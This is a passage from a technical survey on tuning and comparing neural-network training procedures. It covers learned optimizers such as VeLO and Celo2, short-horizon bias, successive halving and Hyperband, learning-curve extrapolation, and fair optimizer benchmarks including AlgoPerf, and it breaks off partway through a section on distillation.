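In one experiment, Vicol and colleagues tuned a learning rate schedule on a toy regression problem with many local minima. Tuning with exact forward-mode gradients got stuck in local minima, while truncated evolution strategies got past them but still had short-horizon bias. PES reached a substantially better solution than either.

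The team also repeated the MNIST test of Wu and colleagues, using the same learning-rate formula and a run of 5,000 steps. Truncated evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, while PES found a good one, even with segments of ten steps. In a third test, a learned optimizer trained an image network for 1,000 steps in segments of four. PES gave lower losses than truncated evolution strategies, and its results varied less across starting points for the optimizer.

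### An unbiased answer for the wrong run length

All of these methods take the horizon T as given, so a gradient that is unbiased for a 300-step run can still lead to a learning procedure that performs poorly over 3,000 steps.

In the two-direction example, the best fixed learning rate for 300 steps is about 0.35. For 3,000 steps it is about 0.078, because the longer run has time to make progress in the flat direction with smaller, less noisy steps.

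| Fixed learning rate | Excess loss at 300 steps | Excess loss at 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.167 | 0.106 |
| 0.078 | 0.333 | 0.025 |

A perfect outer loop with a horizon of 300 steps would choose a rate of 0.35 and end the longer run with about four times the excess loss. That rate is too high, while the one-step window favored a rate that was too low, so a general correction for short horizons would not work.

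### VeLO and the limits of its training range

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) applied evolution strategies to whole training runs. They trained their learned optimizer, also called VeLO, for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, using roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. Each outer-loop update combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. They scored each run by its final training loss, which gave better final results than the average loss used in most earlier work.

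VeLO receives the planned number of training steps at the start and learned to use this information. It increases the size of its updates early in training and shrinks them later, although nobody programmed such a schedule. The loss often drops sharply just before the end, and earlier in the run it may level off or rise. Testing halfway through could therefore badly underestimate how well VeLO performs by the end.

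On 83 fairly small tasks similar to those in its training, VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate every time, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. It did worse outside its training range. Its training used runs of up to 20,000 steps at first, and later some of up to 200,000. Its advantage over other optimizers shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps and disappeared beyond that. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO was far better than a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 steps or more it fell behind the baseline and its own results got worse. Performance also declined on models with more than about 500 million parameters.

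Extending a finished run also caused problems. VeLO had always started from random weights and had never continued past its planned end. The team used 620 tasks to test several ways to continue. Letting the step counter run past the end was the worst method in 52% of cases. Restarting the optimizer from scratch on the trained model often caused the loss to jump. Keeping the optimizer's memory and raising the planned number of steps usually worked best.

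*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation of VeLO, found that the planned length mattered even for ordinary runs. The evaluators set the planned length to either 100% or 75% of the time allowed. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the 75% setting on an advertising dataset, and only with the 100% setting on a task about molecules. Across four tasks, VeLO did not consistently beat standard optimizers with their default settings. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its final training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for the best standard optimizer.

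### Newer learned optimizers

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) took an approach that needs less compute. Its predecessor, *Celo*, learned both an update rule and a step-size schedule, and it did not generalize to large tasks. Celo2 learns only the update rule. It rescales every update to a standard size, and the user chooses the learning rate and schedule. The outer loop therefore no longer has to learn the schedule, which is the part of the procedure that most obviously depends on the length of the run.

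Training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours and used PES with 50-step segments on tiny image tasks of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 remained stable on an ImageNet run of 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as its longest training task, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and outperformed both VeLO and AdamW, a standard version of Adam.

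It is less clear how much of this comes from the learned part, because Celo2 also borrows a matrix operation from Muon and uses Adam for some of the weights. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the standard version of Celo2 led Muon for most of the run but finished behind, with a loss of 3.368 against 3.356. A version with smaller updates finished level with Muon, at 3.3559 against 3.3564. That version differed from Muon only in using the learned update where Muon uses momentum, so the learned part gained 0.0005. One might expect an optimizer trained on average loss to lose an early lead, as the standard version did, but one comparison cannot establish the cause.

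Huang and colleagues introduced restarts from later states of inner training. After each stretch of training, the system saves the state with the lowest loss, which comes just before progress stalls or reverses. The next stretch resumes from that state with 80% probability, so an average of five stretches run in a row before a fresh start. The system also saves the running totals that PES needs, so resuming does not cut off credit for earlier changes.

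The new method's benefit depended heavily on the optimizer's design. The researchers trained a vision transformer (a common type of image model) on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The method raised accuracy from 32.1% to 75.2% with their simpler learned optimizer, but only from 75.9% to 76.4% with the Celo2 design. AdamW reached 74.0%. Celo2's standard-sized updates had apparently solved most of the problem for runs of this length.

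The gains also cannot all come from the restarts. In a test on a small language model, the early imitation of an established optimizer brought a large improvement by itself. Adding the saved states improved the results further, especially later in the run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers still transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and they suspect that training on more than four tiny image tasks would help.

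### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes credit assignment harder because the learning rule changes the agent's behavior and therefore the data it learns from. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describes an outer loop that learned such a rule. A neural network, called the meta-network, replaces a hand-written loss. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change its behavior and predictions. Some of these predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the outer loop can discover what is worth predicting.

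The meta-network starts out random. A large population of agents learns with it, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and computes a gradient for adjusting the meta-network. Over time, this shared learning rule produces better agents.

This outer loop differentiates through the agents' learning, unlike VeLO's. To reduce the memory this takes, the researchers recompute some intermediate results instead of storing them, combine forward- and reverse-mode differentiation, and use lower numerical precision. The project page gives no figure for how many agent updates the gradient spans. If the gradient covers only part of an agent's lifetime, effects beyond that window get no direct credit, even though the agents keep learning for much longer.

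The first version, Disco57, learned from a standard set of 57 Atari games. The researchers then used it unchanged in two new sets of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those environments to the training set to produce a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks and improved when the training environments were more varied. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those in the discovery population, whereas VeLO had failed on larger models and longer runs.

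## Stopping weak candidates early and predicting the rest of the curve

The methods in the previous section adjust one procedure a little at a time. AutoML more often begins with many candidates, such as different combinations of learning rate, batch size and network width, and enough compute for only a few complete runs. It can train every candidate briefly and drop those that lag, or it can use the start of each learning curve to predict where the curve will end. Both methods save a lot of compute, but they can discard a candidate whose benefit arrives late.

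### Successive halving

Successive halving trains all the candidates for a short time, drops the worst, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats until one is left. Despite the name, the surviving share need not be half. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, keep a third by default. With 27 candidates and a full run of 27 units of training, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Candidates | Training each one reaches | Units used |
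|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The total is 108 units if every round starts training from scratch, and 81 if the survivors continue from saved checkpoints. Training all 27 candidates to the end would take 729.

Suppose one unit is 10,000 steps, and 26 of the candidates follow curve A from the opening example while one follows the slow-starting curve B. After one unit, the A candidates have a loss of 3.5 and the B candidate has a loss of 8.0, so successive halving drops the B candidate at the first cut. After 27 units, it would have had the lower loss, 2.22 compared with 2.54.

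### Hyperband

Hyperband hedges against this mistake by running successive halving several times, with the first cut at a different point each time. Li and colleagues call each of these runs a bracket. Every bracket draws new candidates at random and gets roughly the same budget, so a bracket that cuts later can test fewer candidates. For a full run of 27 units, their formula gives four brackets:

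| Candidates at the start | First cut | Later rounds | Units used | Loss of A and B at the first cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 unit | 9 reach 3, 3 reach 9, 1 reaches 27 | 108 | 3.50 and 8.00 |
| 12 | 3 units | 4 reach 9, 1 reaches 27 | 99 | 2.83 and 4.00 |
| 6 | 9 units | 2 reach 27 | 108 | 2.61 and 2.67 |
| 4 | none | all 4 reach 27 | 108 | 2.54 and 2.22 (at the end) |

A lone B among A candidates survives only in the bracket without a cut, because even the latest cut, at 9 units, comes just before the curves cross. That bracket samples four candidates, so if one in 27 possible candidates behaves like B, it has a 14% chance of including one. Using all 423 units for complete runs would cover 15 candidates and raise the chance to 43%. Hyperband can therefore find a candidate that improves late, but it uses most of its budget on brackets that would reject one.

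In Li and colleagues' experiments on three image datasets, waiting longer to cut candidates was mostly unnecessary. Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search, which trains every candidate fully. Repeating only the Hyperband bracket that cuts earliest worked even better on two of the datasets and nearly tied for first on the third.

### What the guarantees require

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analyzed successive halving under one weak assumption, which is that each candidate's loss eventually settles at a final value ν. They write γ(t) for an envelope, the furthest that any candidate's loss can be from its final value after t units of training. The envelope shrinks toward zero, but nobody knows how fast. Two candidates are certain to be in the right order once

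γ(t) < (ν₂ − ν₁)/2

because neither loss can then move far enough to close the gap. In the A/B example the final losses differ by 0.5, and B's loss is 6/t above its final value after t units. The envelope therefore takes 24 units to shrink to half the gap, although the curves already cross after 10.

For the version that drops half the candidates each time, Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that it finds the best of n candidates if the budget exceeds

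2⌈log₂ n⌉ · maxᵢ i(1 + tᵢ)

Here i is a candidate's final rank, and tᵢ is the training needed for the envelope to shrink to half the gap between that candidate and the best one. The brackets around the logarithm mean rounding up. With one B and 26 A's, the formula gives 2 × 5 × 27 × 25 = 6,750 units, whereas training every candidate for 24 units takes only 648. The theorem is still true when curves cross late, but it then offers no saving in training. It is useful when most candidates are so bad that a little training is enough to rule them out.

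A tester can't check the condition either, because the envelope is unknown. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without knowing it, one can never confirm or rule out that a candidate is the best. They prove a limit on how much worse successive halving can do than giving every candidate equal training, but this limit also depends on the envelope early in training, so it is loose when slow starters are present. Li and colleagues show that Hyperband, without knowing the envelope, needs a budget only logarithmically larger than successive halving does. But standard Hyperband never trains a candidate beyond the chosen maximum, so it misses any candidate that would overtake the others later.

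### Rising bandits

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. In a rising bandit, an option's reward grows the more often it is chosen, much as a model improves the longer it trains. This formalizes the problem of choosing among candidates that may improve late, and *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) proves that it has no good general solution.

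The theorem is that no algorithm choosing among k options, even a randomized one, can guarantee more than 3/√k of the best possible total reward, which is 30% for 100 options and 3% for 10,000. The proof uses a case with T choices in total. Every option gives a reward of t/T the t-th time it is chosen, until it has been chosen T/√k times. After that, the reward keeps rising for one randomly selected option and stays flat for the others. With 100 options and 1,000 choices, all the options look identical for their first 100 uses, so there is time to check only ten of them.

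This theorem is about the total payoff from all the choices, while in AutoML the final model is what mainly matters. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) studies how to find the option with the best final payoff. Its bound on the probability of picking the wrong option holds only if the budget is large enough. Better algorithms therefore need some assumption about the shape of the curves, and learning-curve extrapolation makes such assumptions explicit.

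### Predicting the rest of the curve

Extrapolation fits a family of curves to the scores seen so far. One common family is the power law, in which accuracy after t epochs is c − a·t^(−α). Suppose a candidate reaches 50% accuracy after one epoch and 70% after four. The curves 0.90 − 0.40/√t and 0.767 − 0.267/t both pass through these points, but the first predicts 86% at epoch 100 and the second predicts 76%. If the best model so far has 80% accuracy, the candidate should continue under the first curve and stop under the second.

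In 2015, Tobias Domhan, Jost Tobias Springenberg and Frank Hutter dealt with this uncertainty by predicting a range of possible curves. They combined 11 families of curves and sampled many combinations consistent with the observed scores. Their rule stopped a run if its estimated chance of beating the best model so far was 5% or less. When Li and colleagues added this rule to an existing search method, the resulting method was up to seven times faster than random search and beat Hyperband on one of three image datasets.

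The sampling is slow, however. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, replaced it with LC-PFN, a transformer trained on up to 10 million synthetic curves. The network takes the beginning of a curve as input and predicts a probability distribution for each later point. This takes less than a tenth of a second and is over 10,000 times faster than sampling, with similar or better accuracy.

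Adriaensen and colleagues tested LC-PFN on 20,000 real curves from 53 tasks covering tabular, text, image and protein data. They then used the 5% stopping rule to choose among candidates, with a budget equal to 20 full runs. The rule made the search two to six times faster on 45 tasks and up to twice as fast on five, but it failed on the other three.

LC-PFN looks at one curve at a time, and a run that it stops is gone for good. Freeze-thaw search pauses runs instead, and it can resume a weak starter if later evidence makes it look more promising. The version that Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2024) describe in *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* is called ifBO and repeats these steps:

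1. A pretrained network called FT-PFN receives all the partial curves, together with the settings of each candidate.
2. The search draws a random horizon and a random target above the best score so far.
3. It estimates each candidate's chance of exceeding the target within that horizon.
4. It trains the candidate with the highest chance for one more step, often an epoch, and adds the result to the data.

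The random horizon makes the search alternate between quick gains and distant ones. When the researchers replaced this rule with a standard one whose horizon was always one step, ifBO did badly on two of three benchmarks. It also did badly on two of them with a standard rule whose horizon was always the end of training.

The next table gives the mean squared error of predictions after 1,000 observations, for scores between 0 and 1. It compares FT-PFN with two earlier models, one that assumes power laws and DyHPO, which predicts one step ahead.

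| Benchmark | FT-PFN | Power laws | DyHPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCBench | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| PD1 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| Taskset | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

An error of 0.004 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.06, and one of 0.024 to about 0.15. Such predictions can be used to eliminate poor candidates but not to reliably separate two good ones. The power-law model was also far too confident when it was wrong. With a budget of 1,000 steps, ifBO found better settings than the other methods on LCBench and Taskset and was competitive on PD1. Rakotoarison and colleagues say it remains a challenge to reach the efficiency needed for language-model pretraining.

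Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *ICICLE*, built a successor to FT-PFN whose synthetic curves include collapsing runs, recoveries and occasional extreme noise. It has 8.7% as many parameters and performs similarly on the same three benchmarks. They also tested it on 86 image-classification tasks with 33 settings to tune, and measured the remaining gap to the best available score as a share of the range between the worst and best scores. ICICLE's average gap was 0.103, compared with 0.133 for Quick-Tune, a competing method already trained on related tasks. The advantage was clear only on the group of tasks with the largest budget.

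Another approach learns the typical shape of a curve from real past runs. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that this beats both LC-PFN and power laws on LCBench, especially when only a small part of the curve is visible. The choice of formula may matter less if the aim is only to rank candidates. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) compared four families of curves and a weighted mixture of them, and found that all five needed about the same share of the data to reach a target ranking quality.

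### How well early ranks predict final ones

The best evidence for early stopping comes from Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*. They drew 200 random candidates for each of 17 datasets, trained each candidate for one epoch, and then trained the best three for 100 epochs. This took 500 epochs per dataset instead of 20,000. The final model was usually about as good as the one found by training all 200 candidates fully, and successive halving and extrapolation rarely offered a better trade-off between compute and accuracy.

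LC-PFN saved almost no training in these experiments, although its developers had measured speedups. It did worst on very noisy curves. Requiring 95% certainty before stopping, instead of 50%, hardly changed the amount of training under either extrapolation method. Egele and colleagues take this as a sign that the predicted uncertainty is too low.

The one-epoch result applies to fully connected networks, mostly on tabular data. On the classification datasets, the candidates' learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 10, so many candidates were probably easy to reject. The earlier *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) found that common benchmarks often let testers tell good models from bad ones early in training, and it called for harder benchmarks. Searching among optimizers that all work fairly well is a harder test because the differences between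 them are smaller.

*PriorBand* (2023) classifies benchmarks by the correlation between candidates' rankings after 10% of training and their final rankings, and counts a correlation of at least 0.8 as high. Successive halving needs a high correlation to work well. A single early measurement can still mislead, because the correlation may fall again later in training, as it did for the 192 image networks of varying width in the opening section.

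Early scores can also be misleading when learning curves cross. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected curves for more than twenty standard learning methods, plotting error against the number of training examples instead of training time. About 14% of the curves were significantly irregular, meaning that more data sometimes increased the error or that the gains did not steadily diminish. These irregularities were concentrated in a few methods, affecting 58% of the curves for one type of support vector machine but under 2% for gradient boosting.

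They then ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. It almost always chose the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed. In the group whose curves often crossed, it missed both in about 80% of cases when the first cut came at 16 examples, compared with 60% for choosing at random. Results improved when the first cut came at 59 examples. The researchers picked the two groups for their contrast, so the 80% failure rate is not typical.

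A stopping rule can also perform well on average while dropping the rare trials that would have turned out best. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) studies a method that evolves neural networks, and derives a rule for dropping trials that show no learning by the third generation. The rule saved 41.6% of the compute. Compared with Hyperband, it used 64% less compute and gave a higher average score, but Hyperband's best network was slightly better. The paper describes trials as either learning by generation three or never learning, but the rule wrongly dropped some slow starters when applied to older, completed trials.

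### New kinds of procedure

A curve model reflects the procedures its designers had in mind or that produced its training data. A new optimizer or schedule may produce curves of a different shape, which the model may then predict confidently but wrongly. This happened with LC-PFN, which failed on three tasks, all from NAS-Bench-201, an image benchmark whose curves bend in a way that none of the synthetic training curves did. Simple rules that stop a run after several epochs without improvement failed there too.

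Schedules that lower the learning rate late in training pose the same problem. In the two-direction example from the section on short-horizon bias, a power law fitted to the 200 steps at a constant rate would predict an excess loss of roughly 0.5 at step 300, but the actual value is 0.013. VeLO's sharp late drops in loss would be just as hard to predict.

Adding more shapes to the synthetic data, as ICICLE does, covers the failures someone has thought of. Learning from past runs helps if the new runs resemble them. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* took both its past runs and its test curves from LCBench, so its tests do not show how the method would handle a new type of optimizer. Freeze-thaw search can resume a run it paused by mistake, but it won't if the model keeps assigning that run a low chance of success.

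A more direct check is to train a random sample of the rejected candidates to the end, whatever the model predicts. This measures how often the stopping rule rejects a candidate that would have beaten the chosen one, but showing that such mistakes are rare takes many full runs. If ten sampled candidates all finish worse than the chosen one, the share of rejected candidates that would have beaten it could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With thirty, the limit falls to about 10%.

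## Fair comparison at the full training length

Training every finalist to the end avoids the errors of an early test, but the comparison can still be unfair. The result also depends on how speedup is defined, how well the old procedure is tuned, and which learning rate schedule each run follows.

### What a speedup measures

A training speedup is the ratio between the amounts of training that two procedures need to reach the same loss:

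speedup = training needed under the old procedure / training needed under the new one

A tester can measure training in steps, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) or hours on given hardware. If the unit is compute, the compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old procedure to match the new one. A tester can also give both procedures the same budget and compare their final losses.

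The choice of target can reverse which procedure appears better. In the table, procedure A from the opening section is the old procedure and B is the new one.

| Target loss | Steps under A | Steps under B | Speedup from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 0.33 |
| 2.60 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 2.55 | 200,000 | 109,000 | 1.8 |
| 2.40 | never reached | 150,000 | no finite value |

A gap in loss is also hard to interpret without the old procedure's loss curve. Suppose the old procedure has a loss of 2.5 + 1/√D after D billion tokens. If a candidate's loss is 0.01 lower at 16 billion tokens, the old procedure would need 17.4 billion to match it, a speedup of 1.09. The same gap at 100 billion tokens is a speedup of 1.23, because the curve is flatter there and the old procedure needs proportionally more data to lower its loss by 0.01.

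When a new optimizer needs more computation per step, comparing it at equal data can give a different result from comparing it at equal time. If it needs 1.3 times fewer tokens but each step takes 1.5 times as long, its speedup in time is 1.3/1.5, or 0.87, so it is slower overall. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal in a single set of runs in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*. They trained two small language models and a small image model, the latter on two versions of a dataset, with AdamW and with Muon. At equal data, Muon had the lower average loss on all four tasks, by 3% to 22%. At equal time, Muon still led by about 20% on images, but AdamW led by 3% and 7% on language. The optimizer step took 56% to 70% of training time with Muon and 6% to 9% with AdamW.

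Those times come from a basic implementation on one GPU, and Muon's overhead can be much smaller in large, optimized systems. Akhtar and colleagues also chose each optimizer's settings by average loss in shorter runs, which for language lasted 1,000 steps instead of the 5,000 used in the final runs. Using average loss and using shorter runs both favor settings that make fast early progress.

Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, adds that the memory budget can change which optimizer is best. An optimizer that only matches AdamW per token may still be the better choice if it frees enough memory for a batch four times as large.

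### How much of the gain comes from a weak baseline

Papers that propose new optimizers for language models often claim speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives against an AdamW baseline tuned as thoroughly as its rivals. They found that many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore show a twofold speedup over untuned AdamW without being any better than the tuned version.

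Giving every optimizer the same settings is no fairer. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, although the two are similar in design. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately, in three phases:

1. They started from settings close to the published ones and tried a range of values for one setting at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
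2. They identified the settings whose best values change with scale, such as the learning rate, and tuned only those in six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula that predicts the best value of each such setting from the number of parameters N and tokens D, and used it for the largest models. The formula is αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β, with the four constants fitted separately for each setting.

To check the third phase, they ran a full search for AdamW on the largest model. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

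The team trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, each on one, two, four and eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data. That amount is about 20 tokens per parameter and is named after a study of how to divide compute between model size and data. To calculate speedups, the team fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each other optimizer's loss.

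No optimizer exceeded a speedup of 1.4. The fastest were all matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon, SOAP and Kron, which transform the update for a whole table of weights by matrix multiplication, whereas AdamW scales each weight's update separately. Their speedup was about 1.3 to 1.4 on the smaller models, but those tested at 1.2 billion parameters reached only about 1.1. At that size, the lower loss no longer improved benchmark results. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten language benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98%.

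Final rankings also changed with the length of training. Muon did best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. Within a run, the loss curves of two optimizers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate came down. Changing a single setting, such as weight decay, could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too high. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

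### How learning rate decay hides progress

The river-valley picture from the section on short-horizon bias may explain the crossings within runs. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* divides the loss into a river part (the height of the valley floor) and a hill part (the extra height from bouncing between the hillsides). A high learning rate keeps the hill part large, which hides progress along the river until the rate comes down.

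A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore reflects both the progress so far and the current learning rate. Many runs use a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly from its peak to nearly zero at the planned end, reaching half the peak at the midpoint. The table compares two hypothetical optimizers after 50,000 steps, assuming that bouncing adds 0.30 to the loss at the peak rate and proportionally less at lower rates.

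| | Optimizer X, planned for 50,000 steps | Optimizer Y, planned for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| River part | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| Learning rate | almost zero | half the peak |
| Hill part | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Measured loss | 2.80 | 2.85 |

Y has made more progress but has the higher measured loss, because X has finished its schedule and Y has not. Giving both optimizers the same schedule removes this error, but the optimizers may still need different peak learning rates and bounce by different amounts at the same rate.

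Hyperball, a method from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), shows the same pattern in real training. It is designed to keep the overall size of each weight matrix constant, which weight decay otherwise does indirectly. Runs with Hyperball start slightly worse than runs with weight decay and overtake them as the learning rate falls, so a test halfway through could have rejected the method. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 1.2 to 1.3 over AdamW, compared with about 1.1 for Muon with weight decay, and the gap grew with longer training.

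A fair test at several lengths therefore needs a completed schedule for each length. With cosine schedules, testing at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens takes three runs and a total of 350 billion tokens. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run, so a tester can save a checkpoint partway, lower the rate on a short branch from it, and continue the main run from the same checkpoint. If each decay takes up the last tenth of its run, the three tests need only 215 billion tokens.

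### A second benchmark with different winners

The learning-rate schedule can favor one optimizer over another. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that most optimizers did better with a cosine schedule, while Muon did best with warmup-stable-decay. They trained about 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million parameters, and their overall ranking of optimizers differed from that of Wen, Hall and colleagues.

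On the 720-million-parameter model, SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to the Chinchilla length of 14.4 billion tokens. In longer runs, AdamW narrowed the gap and then overtook SOAP. The best optimizers at this size were AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW's faster one, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradient estimates. Batch size strongly affected MARS. It did poorly on small models with batches of 16,000 tokens but came second to AdEMAMix with batches of 262,000. It also came second on the largest model, with batches of about a million tokens.

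SOAP may have lost in longer runs partly because of how Semenov and colleagues chose the settings. To save compute, they tuned each optimizer near the Chinchilla length and generally kept those settings for longer runs. Their tests on a smaller model show that the best settings can depend on training length, since a weight decay of 0.5 beat the usual 0.1 at every length except the longest. When they retuned the optimizers at 16.8 billion tokens, doubling the length of training no longer changed the ranking.

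| | Wen and colleagues, 2025 | Semenov and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 1.2 billion parameters | 720 million parameters |
| Batch size | at least about 400,000 tokens | 16,000 to 2 million tokens |
| Settings for long runs | tuned or predicted for each length | mostly carried over from shorter runs |
| Leading optimizers | Muon, SOAP, Kron | AdEMAMix, MARS |
| SOAP against AdamW in longer runs | SOAP's speedup grew | AdamW overtook SOAP on the largest model |

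Both studies find that weight decay and a very low final learning rate are essential, that poor tuning can reverse a ranking, and that the best optimizer depends on the length of training. Wen and colleagues' initial explanation for the different winners is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, where gradients are noisy and methods that average out noise help most.

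This does not explain the results on the 720-million-parameter model, which used much larger batches. For those results, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002. In their own searches on a model of similar size, 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. They also tuned two separate learning rates for Muon. Rerunning one study's experiments with the other's settings would be a direct test.

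Later work at larger scale also suggests that batch size matters. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token. Muon and a more stable version of SOAP consistently beat AdamW. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, both kept their efficiency per token while AdamW became less efficient. The speedup of 1.1 therefore applies to the models and batches in the 2025 study and may not hold for a frontier training run.

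### AlgoPerf: fixed targets, hardware and tuning

In all of these studies, the researchers themselves decided how to tune the competing optimizers. AlgoPerf is a public benchmark that sets the rules in advance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced it, attributes stalled progress to the lack of a convincing standard for comparing training algorithms.

Entrants submit training algorithms to AlgoPerf, which runs them on tasks such as image classification, speech recognition and translation. Each task has a fixed model, dataset, target score and time limit, and every entry runs on the same hardware. The algorithm controls the weight updates, the choice of data and the batch size, but it can't change the model. Algorithms are scored on the time they take to reach the target, and a missed target counts as infinite time.

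There are two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, entrants specify in advance one range of settings to search for all tasks. The organizers try five combinations and record the fastest time, then repeat this five times and take the median. Under self-tuning, the algorithm gets no external tuning, and any time it spends adjusting its own settings counts toward the result.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. No entry reached the target on every task. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won under external tuning. It was about 28% faster on average than the baseline, tuned NAdamW (a variant of AdamW), but it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights over time instead of following a decay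 schedule, won under self-tuning and was about 8% faster than that track's baseline.

The official score is based on how often an entry comes close to the fastest time, so it rewards reliability. The average speedup penalizes missed targets less, because it treats a miss as if the entry had reached the target just after the time limit. One entry, CASPR Adaptive, came third by average speedup even though it earned a valid time on only four of the eight tasks.

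Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report a newer self-tuning round with 13 entries and nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won, reaching six of the nine targets. The best Muon entry came sixth, but it would have come first if all the targets had been 12% easier. It had narrowly missed several targets, and the official score gives no credit for near misses.

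The runner-up shows that a good result can be credited to the wrong mechanism. It used AdEMAMix and phased in its slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were designed for only about 8,000 to 113,000. The slow average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did phase in the slow average during the runs came twelfth, although it was fast on the language-modeling task.

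The researchers also tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers, and scored each combination by the time limit divided by the time to reach the target. With the best settings for each task, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With one combination for all tasks, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW to 0.99. So the better optimizer depends on how much tuning the user can do. These scores are partly predictions, because the researchers fitted power laws to estimate when unsuccessful runs would have reached the target.

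Other contests, such as the nanogpt speedrun, have looser rules. Speedrun contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs as fast as possible, and METR (2026) uses the contest as an example of measurable AI research. As of April 2026, the contest's public history credited AI agents with four recent improvements. The runs are short, and a record does not isolate the effect of the learning procedure because contestants may change the model and the optimizer together.

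AlgoPerf largely avoids the problem of half-finished schedules, since entrants can plan the schedule around the target. But it gives an algorithm no credit for results beyond the target or after the time limit. If the target were 3.00, procedure B would lose to A no matter how far ahead it would finish in a longer run.

### A hard case: distillation

The opposite mistake is to assume that an optimizer with no visible advantage must have a late one. In *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?*, Ghita and Desai (2026) tested whether the gains of matrix-based optimizers carry over to distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to match the word probabilities of a larger teacher. They used four pairs of Qwen models, with students of 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters that had already gone through pretraining and instruction tuning. They trained each student for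 1,683 updates, or just over three passes through the data.

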